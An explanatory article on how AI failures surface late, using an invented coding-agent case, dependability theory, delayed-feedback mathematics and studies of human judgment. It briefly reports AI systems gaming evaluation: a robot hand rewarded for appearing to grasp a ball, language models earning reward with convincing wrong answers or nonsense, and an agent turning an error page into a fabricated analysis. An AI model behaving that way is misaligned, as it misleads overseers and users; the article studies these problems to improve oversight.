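# Delay between an AI system's failure and its observable consequences

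## What it means for a failure to surface late

When an AI system goes wrong, the consequences may show within seconds or only after months or years. If a chatbot gives a user the wrong train time, the user can complain the same day. But if an AI system writes a program with a security flaw, the program may run well until someone exploits the flaw, and a chatbot that flatters a user may change that person's beliefs too slowly for anyone to notice. Engineers in most fields make their products safe by using them, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. Delay interferes with this method because the faulty system stays in use before anyone can see the consequences.

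An invented case shows the stages. A small company sells an online invoicing service and writes much of its software with a coding *agent*, an AI system that carries out a task through many steps using tools such as a terminal or a browser. On 3 March 2026, a developer asks the agent for a page from which customers can download their invoices. The agent builds a page that checks whether a visitor has logged in, but not whether the invoice belongs to that visitor. Anyone with an account can therefore read another customer's invoice by changing a number in the page's address. The tests pass because none of them tries to open another customer's invoice.

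The page works for five months. On 14 August a stranger opens an account, uses a script to run through the invoice numbers, and copies 4,000 invoices. The server logs every request, but nobody reads the log. On 2 September a customer complains of a fraudulent payment demand that quotes one of her invoices. The developers suspect a stolen password, then their email provider, and find the missing check only on 12 September. The corrected page goes live three days later.

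| Date (2026) | Event | Delay that ends here | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | The agent leaves out the check | | |
| 14 August | A stranger copies the invoices | Surfacing delay | 164 days |
| 2 September | A customer complains | Detection delay | 19 days |
| 12 September | The developers find the missing check | Attribution delay | 10 days |
| 15 September | The corrected page goes live | Repair delay | 3 days |
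| | | **Feedback delay** | **196 days** |

The missing check is the *fault*, meaning the wrong action, decision or piece of code that leads to later harm. The copying is the first *symptom*, meaning the first consequence of the fault that someone could observe. The *surfacing delay* is the time from the fault to its first symptom, and the *detection delay* is the time from that symptom until someone notices it. The *attribution delay* runs from then until someone identifies the fault, and the *repair delay* runs from that identification until a corrected system is in use. The *feedback delay* is the sum of all four. Until 2 September the missing check was a *latent flaw*, a fault that is present but has produced no noticed symptom.

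In this case, 84% of the feedback delay passed before any symptom appeared. If the developers had worked twice as fast on the repair, they would have saved a day and a half.

The stages need not happen in strict order. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on routes to catastrophe, describes a similar sequence (detect, understand, decide, intervene) and points out that an automatic limit can act on a warning sign before anyone understands the problem. A cap on downloads per account would have stopped the script on 14 August, but it would not have recovered the invoices already copied. The paper also notes that stopping the source of a harm can leave its earlier consequences in place.

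### Fault, error and failure

Much of this vocabulary comes from dependable computing and predates AI agents. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes failures, errors and faults, which people conflate in ordinary speech. A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, and it lies dormant until some input activates it.

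On the invoice page, the stranger's request activates the fault, which is the missing check. The server then has the wrong customer's invoice ready to send, which is an error, and the failure occurs when it sends the invoice. Many errors never cause a failure, because another part of the system blocks them or the program overwrites the wrong value before using it. How long a fault stays dormant depends on the fault and on how people use the system. According to Avižienis and colleagues, most faults that remain in large programs become active only under complex and rare combinations of circumstances that are very hard to reproduce. These conditions lengthen both the surfacing delay and the attribution delay.

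Their account also treats a component's failure as a fault in the larger system that contains or depends on it. They list faulty development tools among the sources of software faults, and a coding agent is such a tool. The agent failed on 3 March, when it delivered wrong code. That failure was a dormant fault in the invoicing service, which did not itself fail until 14 August. In late failures of AI systems, the AI system's own failure is commonly over quickly but leaves a fault in something else, such as a program, a half-finished task or a person's beliefs.

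One can keep asking for earlier causes, such as why the agent left out the check. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, an earlier report by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, uses "fault" for the cause at which this search stops, and where it stops depends on who is asking. For the company's developers, the fault is the missing check. For its managers, it may be their own decision to publish the agent's code without having a person read it. For the firm that made the agent, it is whatever in the way the agent was made gives it a tendency to omit such checks. As long as that tendency remains, repairing one page doesn't make the agent any less likely to omit the check from the next.

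### Latent failures in organisations

The psychologist James Reason studied the inquiries into disasters such as Bhopal, Chernobyl and the capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* at Zeebrugge. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990), he distinguished *active failures*, which are errors and violations with an immediate bad effect, from *latent failures*, which are decisions or actions whose damage may lie dormant for a long time, until they combine with a local trigger. The *Herald* left harbour with its bow doors open because of an oversight by the crew, but the crew was overworked and short-staffed, and management was pressing hard to keep to the schedule.

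As evidence, Reason cited an analysis of 180 event reports from the American nuclear industry in 1983 and 1984, which had identified 387 root causes. Operators had initiated only about 8% of them; most of the others lay in maintenance or in decisions by management. The figures support him, but investigators assign root causes after the event, and those who look further back will find more decisions to blame. Reason had a similar concern about his own metaphor of "resident pathogens", which he wrote would be worth little if people could identify latent failures only in retrospect, from a particular accident.

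In *Human error*, Reason (2000) was more confident than he had been ten years earlier. He held that people can find and remedy latent conditions before anything bad happens, whereas the specific forms of active failures are often hard to foresee. Whether he is right matters a great deal for late failures, because a reviewer who reads the invoice code in April and sees the missing check removes both the surfacing and detection delays. But organisations have weak incentives to look. Reason observed in 1990 that feedback about production is quick and clear, while feedback about safety is intermittent, often deceptive, and perhaps compelling only after a major accident.

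### How training puts a fault into an AI system

The agent's maker faces a different kind of repair, because nobody writes an agent's inclinations line by line. An AI system is built around a *model*, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines as a program, often created by learning from data, that processes inputs and generates outputs. The system also includes other components, such as a user interface or a content filter. The model learns through *training*, in which an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs score well. *Deployment* is the release of the finished system for real use.

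An important part of training a language model, which produces text or code, uses human judgements. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the usual steps. People write examples of good behaviour, and the model learns to imitate them. People then state which of several outputs they prefer, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict their preferences. Finally, the language model learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Developers usually add a penalty for straying far from the earlier model. Without it, *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, the language model may write nonsense that still earns a high reward.

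A failure surfaces late when its consequences appear after people have judged the work. A rater who tried the invoice page in March would have found that it worked and marked it as good, and training would have strengthened whatever habit produced it. The leak in August falls outside the *evaluation window*, the period after an action during which its results count towards judging it.

### Failures that evaluators cannot recognise, and failures that are rare

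Raters also misjudge what they can see. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) cites an experiment in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators believed it was holding the ball and rewarded the wrong behaviour. *Deep Learning for Physicists* describes the same problem with text, where a wrong answer that looks convincing may get a high rating. Researchers call the problem of supervising a model more capable than its supervisors *scalable oversight*.

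A failure that evaluators miss is not necessarily late. A second camera would have exposed the robot hand immediately. When a failure is late, even an observer who knew everything that had happened so far would find no harm yet. Better-equipped evaluators miss fewer failures. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites work in which people who used an AI system trained to criticise code caught more bugs than people working alone. Such evaluators help with late failures only to the extent that they can recognise a fault before it has any effect. The invoice case involves both problems, since a sharper reviewer would have seen the omission in March.

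Rarity is easier to separate from delay, at least in the arithmetic. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) starts from the fact that a model may give only safe answers in a small trial and then reveal dangerous information somewhere among billions of requests. Suppose one request in a million draws out a harmful answer. The probability of seeing at least one in a trial of *n* requests is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^*n*, or about 0.1% for a thousand requests. After release, at ten million requests a day, about ten such answers appear on the first day, so the failure surfaces within hours even though it is rare. Jones and colleagues found that the largest probabilities they observed in a limited test grew predictably with the number of requests, and used this to forecast failures for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tried.

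More trials shorten the delay if a fault appears only when something triggers it, but not if the harm takes time to develop. A tester who had typed another customer's number into the invoice page in March would have seen the symptom within a minute. But if a person slowly loses a skill because an assistant now does the work, a million conversations with other people on the same afternoon will not make the loss appear any sooner.

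### Three cases that test the definition

Some harm begins at once and goes unnoticed. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, documented 22 such incidents over eight weeks in a personal-assistant agent that he built and ran himself. They went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days, although the system had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks. In roughly 70% of cases, a person looking at the output caught the problem. In one incident, a component failed to find a file and fell back to working without a filter. It logged this, but nobody read the entry, and the fallback lasted five days. In another, an error page got into a language model's input, and the model turned it into an analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The user received the fabricated analysis as a routine digest.

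Here the surfacing delay is close to zero, and nearly all the waiting is detection delay. These failures still fit the definition because the feedback arrives late, but better monitoring can help with them, unlike with failures that have no symptom. Wu's figures come from a single system, and he classified the incidents with an AI collaborator, without independent checks. He also notes that the study misses failures that were still silent when it ended, so the true range may well extend beyond 60 days.

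The definition is harder to apply when harm builds up without any single faulty act. Avižienis and colleagues describe "software aging", in which a program gradually fills up its memory or accumulates rounding errors until it slows down or stops. No single operation does the damage, but the code contains a fault that can be dated, so the definition still works. It works less well for the world imagined in the essay *Low stakes alignment*, where AI systems make things worse in "a thousand tiny pieces", none of which people can understand. For example, a chatbot that agrees a little too readily may give no answer that a reviewer would reject. The best course is to treat the tendency itself as the fault and measure the delay from deployment. Under this convention, the first symptom is the point at which somebody could measure the accumulated change, so the surfacing delay depends partly on the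 instruments available.

Some faults never do harm. If the invoicing company had closed in July, the missing check would still have been a fault by Avižienis and colleagues' definition, though a dormant one. There would have been no symptom and so no feedback delay to calculate. But in June, nobody watching the page from outside could have distinguished this fault from one that was two months away from a leak. A period without visible harm is reassuring only if it is long compared with the time that harm would take to appear.

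### When is it enough to fix failures as they appear?

According to the essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, people in most technical fields can successfully improve a design by trying it, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. If this process also works for AI, the essay argues, humanity probably survives, so most of the danger lies in situations where the process breaks down. The essay is about human extinction, but the reasoning also applies to smaller harms. The argument depends on people acting on the problems they see, which they do not always do.

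*Low stakes alignment* states more exactly when the loop is enough. Suppose any one decision can cause a loss of at most ρ, and an AI system makes *k* decisions before its developers can retrain it on the results. The target is for the system's total shortfall over *T* decisions, compared with a well-behaved system, to be on the order of ρ*k*√*T*. Since √*T* grows more slowly than *T*, the average shortfall per decision shrinks as the system learns. The guarantee is meaningful only if ρ*k*, the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. A proof exists only for models mathematically simpler than the neural networks in use, though the essay gives reasons to expect similar behaviour from neural networks.

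The formula assumes that developers know how good each decision was when they retrain. In the invoice case, it therefore counts the three days of repair but omits the other 193. The essay acknowledges that the quality of some decisions may become clear only years later, and proposes training on the best expectation available at the time. This is reasonable where evaluators can foresee the consequences, but in March the company's developers thought the page was fine.

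Deployed systems may also contain a disproportionate share of faults that surface late. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) points out that organisations rarely adopt a system that looks obviously broken. If developers remove the faults that show early, the faults that reach wide use will tend to be those that show late. Nobody has measured this effect, but the argument makes it more important to know when fixing failures as they appear still makes a system safe, even if they appear late. That depends largely on how much harm a fault can do before its correction takes effect, and on whether anyone can find the fault before it causes harm.

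## How delay weakens correction: four calculations

The harm that builds up before a correction takes effect depends on the length of the delay, how often faults occur, how quickly use grows and how strongly people react to what they see. Four simple models separate these influences. The numbers in the examples are invented, and each model leaves out much of what happens in practice.

### The stock of undiscovered faults

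Suppose that programmers, human or AI, introduce faults into a body of software at a steady average rate λ, and that a fault stays undiscovered for an average time *W*. The average number of undiscovered faults, *N*, is then

*N* = λ*W*.

This is Little's law, a theorem of queueing theory that John Little proved in 1961. If ten customers an hour enter a shop and each stays half an hour, the shop has five customers in it on average. Likewise, if 50 new faults appear each month and take 24 months on average to discover, there are 1,200 undiscovered faults.

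The law holds regardless of the order in which people find the faults or how widely the delays vary around their average. But it does require that, over the long run, people find as many faults as they introduce. If people never find some faults, the average delay is infinite and the stock keeps growing.

In the settled state, the developers find 50 faults a month whether the average delay is one month or 24. A manager who looks only at the monthly count therefore can't tell a stock of 50 hidden faults from a stock of 1,200. With the 24-month delay, the developers would still have 1,200 faults to find even if they stopped introducing new ones.

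The law also holds for each stage of the process. If 50 faults a month went through the same delays as the missing check on the invoice page, which took 196 days from fault to repair, about 322 would be unrepaired at any time. Of these, 270 would have no symptom yet, 31 would have a symptom that nobody had noticed, 16 would be under investigation and 5 would be waiting for a corrected version.

An average delay can combine two different kinds of fault. Suppose that of every 50 new faults, 25 are fast and come to light after one month, while 25 are slow and take 47 months. The average is still 24 months and the stock is still 1,200, but the stock now consists of 25 fast faults and 1,175 slow ones. Slow faults are half of the new faults but 98% of the stock. If the developers found every fast fault immediately, the stock would shrink by only 2%.

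### Growth and the share of harm that is visible

A steady rate suits a mature product better than one that is spreading quickly. Suppose instead that use doubles every *d* months and has done so for a long time, that a constant share of uses involves a faulty action, and that each faulty action produces its first symptom exactly *L* months later. The total number of faulty actions so far also doubles every *d* months. *L* months ago, that total had gone through *L*/*d* fewer doublings, so the share of faulty actions old enough to have produced a symptom is

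2^(−*L*/*d*).

If use doubles every six months and symptoms take 24 months to appear, use doubles four times during the delay, and one in 16 faulty actions has led to symptoms. When people have seen 100 cases of harm, the system has already taken 1,600 faulty actions. The other 1,500 will lead to symptoms even if everyone stops using the system that day, unless someone can intervene before the harm develops.

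| Use doubles every | Symptoms take 3 months | Symptoms take 12 months | Symptoms take 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 6 months | 71% | 25% | 6% |
| 12 months | 84% | 50% | 25% |

If use stays constant, waiting solves the problem, because after ten years 80% of the faulty actions would be more than 24 months old. If use doubles every six months, that share stays at one in 16 for as long as the growth lasts. When the growth stops, new symptoms keep doubling every six months for another two years, although neither the system nor the way people use it has become any worse.

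Growth also distorts estimates of how often a system fails. Suppose people have used a system 1.6 million times and 1% of those uses went wrong. Of the 16,000 faulty uses, 1,000 have produced symptoms. An analyst who divides the 1,000 symptoms by all 1.6 million uses gets a failure rate of 0.06%, which is 16 times too low. Counting only the 100,000 uses that are at least 24 months old gives the correct 1%. But the analyst has to know how long symptoms take to appear, and nobody knows this when a kind of harm is new. The corrected figure also describes the system as it was two years ago.

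Assuming that every symptom takes equally long to appear makes the result too pessimistic. If delays vary around the same average, some symptoms appear early. If the average delay is still 24 months but a latent fault has the same chance of surfacing in every month, whatever its age, about 27% of the faulty actions will have produced symptoms, rather than 6%. These early cases can serve as a warning if someone recognises that they are only part of the problem.

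### Correcting by old reports

Stock and growth determine how much harm is on its way, but they leave out what developers do once they start to react. Often they adjust something that can be wrong in either direction, such as how readily a chatbot refuses requests. Let *x*(*t*) be the gap at time *t* between how the system behaves and how its developers want it to behave, so that a positive gap means too many refusals and a negative gap too few. The developers push against the gap with strength *g*, but their reports describe the gap as it was τ months ago:

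*x*′(*t*) = −*g* · *x*(*t* − τ).

Here *x*′(*t*) is the rate at which the gap changes. A strength of 0.1 a month means the developers make a correction each month equal to 10% of the reported gap. The equation assumes that the gap doesn't grow by itself, that the delay is constant, and that the developers treat old reports as current.

The outcome depends only on the product *g*τ. Haskovec (2020), in *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*, sets out the thresholds for *g* = 1, and a change in the unit of time extends them to any strength:

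- If *g*τ is at most 1/e, or about 0.37, the gap can close smoothly.
- If *g*τ lies between 1/e and π/2, or about 1.57, the gap swings from one side to the other, but the swings die away.
- If *g*τ is greater than π/2, the swings grow without limit.

At exactly π/2, the system can go on swinging by the same amount forever. With a delay of 12 months, the developers must therefore keep the correction below about 0.13 a month to close the gap, and below about 0.03 a month to avoid swings. The next table shows a gap that stood at 10 until the developers began to correct it.

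| Strength *g* per month | *g*τ for a 12-month delay | What happens to a gap of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.36 | 6.4 after one year, 3.4 after two, 1.7 after three |
| 0.10 | 1.2 | Swings to −7 in month 22, then to 4.6 in month 48 |
| 0.25 | 3.0 | Swings to −25 in month 16, then to 56 in month 37 |

In the last row, every report during the first year shows a gap of 10, so the developers reduce it by 2.5 a month. The true gap reaches zero after four months, but the reports still describe the chatbot as it was before the first adjustment. By the end of the year the gap is −20, and the chatbot refuses far too little. Without the delay, the same policy would have halved the gap in under three months.

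Weaker correction avoids the swings, but it closes the gap slowly. The gap shrinks fastest in the long run when *g*τ is exactly 1/e, and even then only by about 63% in each period of length τ. If reports are a year old, no fixed correction strength can shrink the gap by more than about 63% a year in the long run.

Real delays vary, which helps stability. *Optimal linear stability condition for scalar differential equations with distributed delay* (Bernard and Crauste, 2014) proved that a loop that is stable with one fixed delay is also stable when delays are spread around the same average. A team that knows only its average delay can therefore use the fixed-delay limit as a conservative limit.

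If the gap grows by itself, however, reducing the strength of the correction is no longer a safe solution. Adding a term *r* · *x*(*t*) to the equation makes an uncorrected gap grow at rate *r*. A correction weaker than *r* can't keep up with the growth, while one that is too strong overshoots. *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* (2025) proves that no strength works once the delay reaches 1/*r*. With a 12-month delay, every fixed correction of this kind fails if *r* is at least one twelfth per month, a rate at which the gap doubles roughly every eight months.

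These limits apply to people who follow a fixed rule. A developer who remembers that she has already cut refusals by half need not cut them again when another year-old complaint comes in. Control engineers use the same idea when they build controllers that predict the effect of corrections not yet visible in the measurements. Prediction can make longer delays tolerable, but it requires a good model of how the system responds, and people often lack one for a chatbot with millions of users. The equation is also linear, and Haskovec points out that equations of this form arise as approximations to many nonlinear models in biology and physics. Such an approximation is reliable only for small gaps.

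### Learning from late results

The fourth model, from Paul Christiano's essay *Low stakes alignment* (2021), concerns an AI system that learns from the results of its own decisions. Informally, stakes are low if no small set of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour over a long period counts.

The formal target, a total loss of order ρ*k*√*T* over *T* decisions, requires an exact definition of the loss from a single decision. Let *U*ₜ(*y*) be the expected value of the outcome if the system answers decision *t* with *y* and behaves well afterwards. The stake ρ is the most that the choice of *y* can change this value. With latency *k*, data up to decision *t* can influence decision *t* + *k*.

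Christiano first shows that the losses from the separate decisions add up to the total loss. This holds because *U*ₜ assumes good behaviour after decision *t*, so the value that remains after the system's actual answer equals the value of behaving well from decision *t* + 1 onwards. Christiano then uses a known result about *stochastic gradient descent*, a training method that adjusts a model slightly after each example or small batch. If the measure of error is convex (roughly bowl-shaped), this method keeps the sum of the losses to order √*T*. Christiano works through the case *k* = 1 and expects larger values of *k* to behave in basically the same way.

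However, this bound is useful only if *k* is small enough. A system making *T* decisions, each with a stake of at most ρ, can't lose more than ρ*T* in total. Ignoring the constant factor hidden by "of order", the bound ρ*k*√*T* reaches this maximum when *k* equals √*T*. For 10,000 decisions, this happens at *k* = 100, where the bound is 10,000ρ. Even a system that got every decision as wrong as possible would satisfy it.

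Since *k* counts decisions rather than days, a busy system reaches this point easily. If a system makes 1,000 decisions a day and retraining takes 30 days, *k* is 30,000. The bound guarantees nothing until the system has made 900 million decisions, which would take almost 2,500 years.

Much of this pessimism comes from the formula rather than from delay itself. Researchers in *online learning*, the study of programs that must decide repeatedly while they learn, have found better bounds. They measure *regret*, the loss compared with the best fixed strategy chosen in hindsight. *On delayed prediction of individual sequences* (Weinberger and Ordentlich, 2002) studies a learner whose results always arrive after the same delay. It finds that the best protection against the worst case is to split the decisions among several independent learners. If enough learners take turns, each gets the result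 of its last decision before its next turn, so none experiences any delay. With *k* learners, each handles only *T*/*k* decisions. If a learner without delay has regret of order √*T*, the *k* learners together have regret of order *k* · √(*T*/*k*), which equals √(*kT*).

For *T* = 10,000 and *k* = 100, this gives 1,000ρ instead of 10,000ρ, or a tenth of the maximum. As a share of the maximum, the loss is √(*k*/*T*). The decision rate also cancels out, so this share is the square root of the ratio of the delay to the time the system has been in use. The busy system would fall below a tenth of the maximum after 3,000 days (about eight years) with a 30-day delay, and after a century with a 12-month delay.

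*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) extended the method to delays that vary. The procedure adds a new learner whenever every existing one has a result outstanding, so the regret depends on the largest number of results outstanding at once. The average number outstanding is at most the average delay, as expected from Little's law with one decision per unit of time. Occasional delays can be very long, provided the average is finite. According to *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (2016), earlier work on unbounded delays relied on strong assumptions or gave only weak bounds. That paper proves convergence in the limit, which is less useful for estimating how much will go wrong in the next year.

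### What Christiano's latency leaves out

The latency *k* covers only retraining, so it omits most of the delay in the invoice case. For outcomes that take years to appear, Christiano's reply is to train on the best expectation available at the time.

*Towards formalizing universality* contains a fuller defence of this move. Christiano says that one set of beliefs *dominates* another, for a particular observer, if the observer would still trust the first set after learning what both contain. Christiano would prefer the first set to be more accurate about every question, but he thinks this is unachievable because even true evidence will push some estimates in the wrong direction. He thinks the weaker standard is enough because people worry about AI safety when they have reason to expect something bad, so a technique that removes that reason addresses the concern, even though something bad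 may still happen.

Evaluators who can't foresee a harm may still get help from the AI system if it has the relevant knowledge. Christiano suspects that a good training objective requires something like "knowing what the model knows". If the coding agent had information from which a reviewer could infer that the invoice page lacked a check, extracting that information would have exposed the fault in March. But if the agent and its evaluators share a mistaken expectation, the relevant latency is again the whole feedback delay.

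The standard also depends on whose expectations count. In Christiano's example, Google's engineers may believe their AI serves users reasonably well, while a user with different beliefs disagrees. If the outcome takes years to appear, neither side can settle the disagreement by pointing to results.

### When delay costs little

There is a good case that delay often does little damage. Joulani and colleagues found that its effect depends heavily on whether the problem stays the same. In the worst case, delay multiplies the regret, but it only adds a fixed amount if the results of each option come independently from one unchanging distribution. An old result for an option is then as informative as a new one, so the learner can store results as they arrive and use them in any order.

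If the average values of two options differ by ρ, with *k* = 100 and *T* = 10,000, delay adds at most about 100ρ to a loss of order 100ρ that the learner would have had anyway. The total is around 2% of the maximum loss, and the extra loss stays the same if the system makes ten million decisions. Joulani and colleagues believed that this contrast between multiplying and adding held in general, but their proof that the worst-case loss was unavoidable covered only cases where the learner eventually finds out how every option would have done.

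Their example of delayed feedback is web advertising. A program has to choose advertisements for new visitors before it knows whether earlier visitors clicked. A poor choice loses a little revenue, the program can show something else next time, and next week's visitors will probably behave much like this week's. Having a thousand results still pending is therefore no cause for alarm. The same is true of many faults in AI systems, such as a chatbot giving slightly long answers.

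The favourable result requires that the length of the delay be unrelated to whether the outcome is good or bad, a condition that late failures often violate. On the invoice page, the good news that customers could download their invoices came the same day, while the bad news took more than five months. A learner that used results as they arrived would have become more confident in the page throughout the spring and summer.

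Small stakes per decision also don't help if the losses add up to something people can't undo. Christiano acknowledges that a situation could deteriorate through many small changes. The company could not take back the 4,000 copied invoices, even though it could correct its page in three days.

Finally, the same kind of problem has to persist for at least as long as the delay. If developers replace a model every six months and a symptom takes 24 months to appear, they see it four versions later. Learning about the fault then helps them only to the extent that the current version still has it.

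## Why people judge poorly when outcomes arrive late

The calculations above mostly assume that people and learning programs use a result sensibly once they have it, but people often don't. Psychologists have long tried to explain why some professionals learn from experience while others only become more confident.

### When intuition deserves trust

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying how intuitive judgement goes wrong, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other experts whose intuition often works very well. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they settled on two conditions under which a professional's intuition deserves trust. The environment must have stable relationships between cues a person can identify and what happens next. The person must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice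 with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and found a set of cues, some of which weren't in the medical literature. A person picking stocks has no such cues to learn, because the share price already reflects any useful public information. Long-term political forecasting has the same problem, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experienced experts did it no more accurately than untrained newspaper readers.

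Kahneman and Klein also draw on a 1992 review in which James Shanteau reported that researchers had found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters and insurance analysts, while experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts did poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors were skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting fraud.

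Kahneman and Klein note that psychotherapists and finance professionals may get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements, while feedback on their long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". The confidence they gain from short-term judgements carries over to long-term ones, and they can't tell from that feeling alone that they have moved outside the area where they are skilled.

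However, the lists don't isolate the effect of delay. A stockbroker can find out within a day whether a share went up and still can't learn to predict it. Delay matters most where valid cues exist but the person never finds out which cues are valid.

Feedback can also arrive promptly and teach the wrong lesson. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called such environments *wicked*, as opposed to *kind* environments, where feedback is plentiful and accurate. His example, as Kahneman and Klein retell it, is an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues, and he didn't wash his hands between patients. Many of them then fell ill. Typhoid usually takes a week or more to develop, which made it easier for him to mistake infections he had caused for correct predictions.

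People may stay confident in their judgments even after accurate feedback shows that those judgments are poor. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. Statistics from the training school showed that his unit's assessments predicted almost nothing, but he still felt that he understood each new candidate. He later called this the *illusion of validity*.

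### Forgetting what is already on its way

Experiments with simulated businesses show more directly what people do when their actions take time to work. In the best known, the Beer Distribution Game, four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. The retailer sells to customers and orders beer from the wholesaler, who orders from the distributor, who orders from the factory, which brews its own. Beer takes at least three weeks of game time to arrive. Each week, players are charged 50 cents for every case in stock and a dollar for every case they owe but can't deliver. Customers buy four cases a week until week 5, then eight a week for the rest of the game. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the players can't talk to each other.

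Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, analysed eleven games with 44 players, including students and business executives. Teams' costs averaged ten times those of a simple ordering rule that used the same limited information. Customer demand rose once, by four cases a week, but factory orders climbed to an average peak of 32. Stocks ran out, then piled up far beyond what anyone needed.

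To find out why, Sterman fitted a formula to each player's orders:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × beer on order).

Here α is how strongly the player reacts to a shortage, and β is the share of the beer on order that the player takes into account, from 0 (none until it arrives) to 1 (all of it). The target includes an allowance for beer in transit, and an order can't fall below zero. In Sterman's simulations, the lowest-cost policy had β = 1. The players averaged 0.34, and only five of the 44 counted more than two thirds of the beer they had on order.

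The player running the factory in a team called Grizzly ignored orders already on their way (β = 0) and ordered 65% of any shortage each week (α = 0.65). A player who does this when 20 cases short orders 13 extra, sees no improvement the next week, and orders 13 more. By the time the first delivery arrives, she has ordered 39 extra cases for a shortage of 20. The actual player's orders peaked at 50 cases a week, and the factory later had 69 cases in stock while its only customer was ordering about five a week. In another team, the orders reaching the factory swung even more, but the player counted everything on its way and cut back before the shortage peaked, and the factory's orders swung less than its customer's.

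The developers in the earlier example who kept cutting a chatbot's refusals because of year-old reports made the Grizzly player's mistake.

After each game, Sterman asked the players to sketch what they thought customers had ordered. Most drew a rise to between 12 and 40 cases, then a collapse, and some refused to believe the true figures. Few suggested that their own orders had caused the swings. People who blame unpredictable customers will ask for better forecasts, but Sterman points out that even a perfect forecast won't stop a manager who ignores outstanding orders from ordering too much.

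Sterman started with 48 games and dropped 37 because the players' records contained errors. The dropped games tended to be somewhat worse, so the published results probably make the players look better than they were. A stronger objection is that players who can't see customer demand have some reason to order extra. But in a later experiment, researchers removed the operational causes of the swings, including uncertainty about demand, and players still undercounted the beer they had ordered but not yet received.

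### Strategies that pay quickly

Players in the beer game overshoot a goal they understand, but delay can also lead people to pursue the wrong goal. *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies* (Rahmandad and Gary, 2020) reports two experiments with a simulated service firm, one with members of the general public and one with experienced managers. A conference summary, *Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance*, gives the details of an experiment with the same kind of firm.

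In that experiment, 249 participants recruited online set employees' pay and the way the firm organised their work. One good strategy was to keep wages low and jobs simple, which raised profits quickly. The other was to pay more and build a skilled workforce, which was 50% more profitable in the long run, although profits fell before they rose. Participants ran the firm four times, for 24 simulated quarters each time, and then chose the strategy they thought would do best in the long term. The experimenters paid them according to how well they chose.

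Participants who had faced long delays chose lower pay and simpler work, and their firms earned significantly less. Random variation in profits also hurt performance, but only when delays were short. Delay, the other experimental conditions and the participants' backgrounds together explained only about 7% of the variation in performance.

In a hypothetical run of the game, a participant raises pay in the third quarter and watches profits fall for a year. She loses patience and cuts pay in the eighth quarter. Costs drop at once while the skills built by her earlier spending still bring in customers, so profits jump. She credits the cut, although much of the gain came from the policy she has just abandoned. By the time the skilled staff have left and profits fall again, she has made several more decisions that she could blame.

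In Rahmandad and Gary's study of a simulated firm, longer delays drew both experienced managers and the general public towards strategies with rapid returns. Delay and uncertainty also made people stick with the strategy they had favoured at the start. Managers were more confident in their initial beliefs, so without prompt results to contradict them, they did worse than the general public when the firm didn't work as they expected.

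### Is it really the delay?

The evidence that delay itself worsens performance is more mixed than these results suggest. In *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*, Diehl (1989) asked people to keep a simulated stock at the right level while their own actions also affected the disturbances they were trying to correct. People performed worse as this side effect grew stronger, but Diehl could not show that the length of the delay had any effect. In *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making*, Diehl and Sterman (1995) varied the delay again and found that longer delays made people perform worse.

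Researchers also disagree about whether practice helps. In *Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets*, Paich and Sterman (1993) had people repeatedly manage a new product in a simulated market. Practice raised the average score, but complex feedback lowered experienced players' scores as much as beginners'. In another set of stock-control games, by contrast, the gap between players with and without delays narrowed with practice.

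In all these games, the delays were short in real time. People usually learned and played the beer game in 90 minutes, so a simulated three-week wait for beer lasted less than eight minutes, which is too short for players to forget an order. The difficulty comes from having to make more decisions before seeing the result of the first, and from not knowing which decision produced that result. Christiano's latency *k* also counts decisions rather than days. By that measure, a reviewer who approves 20 pieces of code a day faces a long delay even if every flaw is found within a month.

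### People who review AI's work

Code review can meet Kahneman and Klein's first condition but not the second. The code often contains strong cues, such as the missing check on the invoice page, which a trained reader could have spotted. But a reviewer who overlooks such a flaw may get no sign of her mistake for months, and when a complaint does arrive, it may go to another team that fixes the page without telling her.

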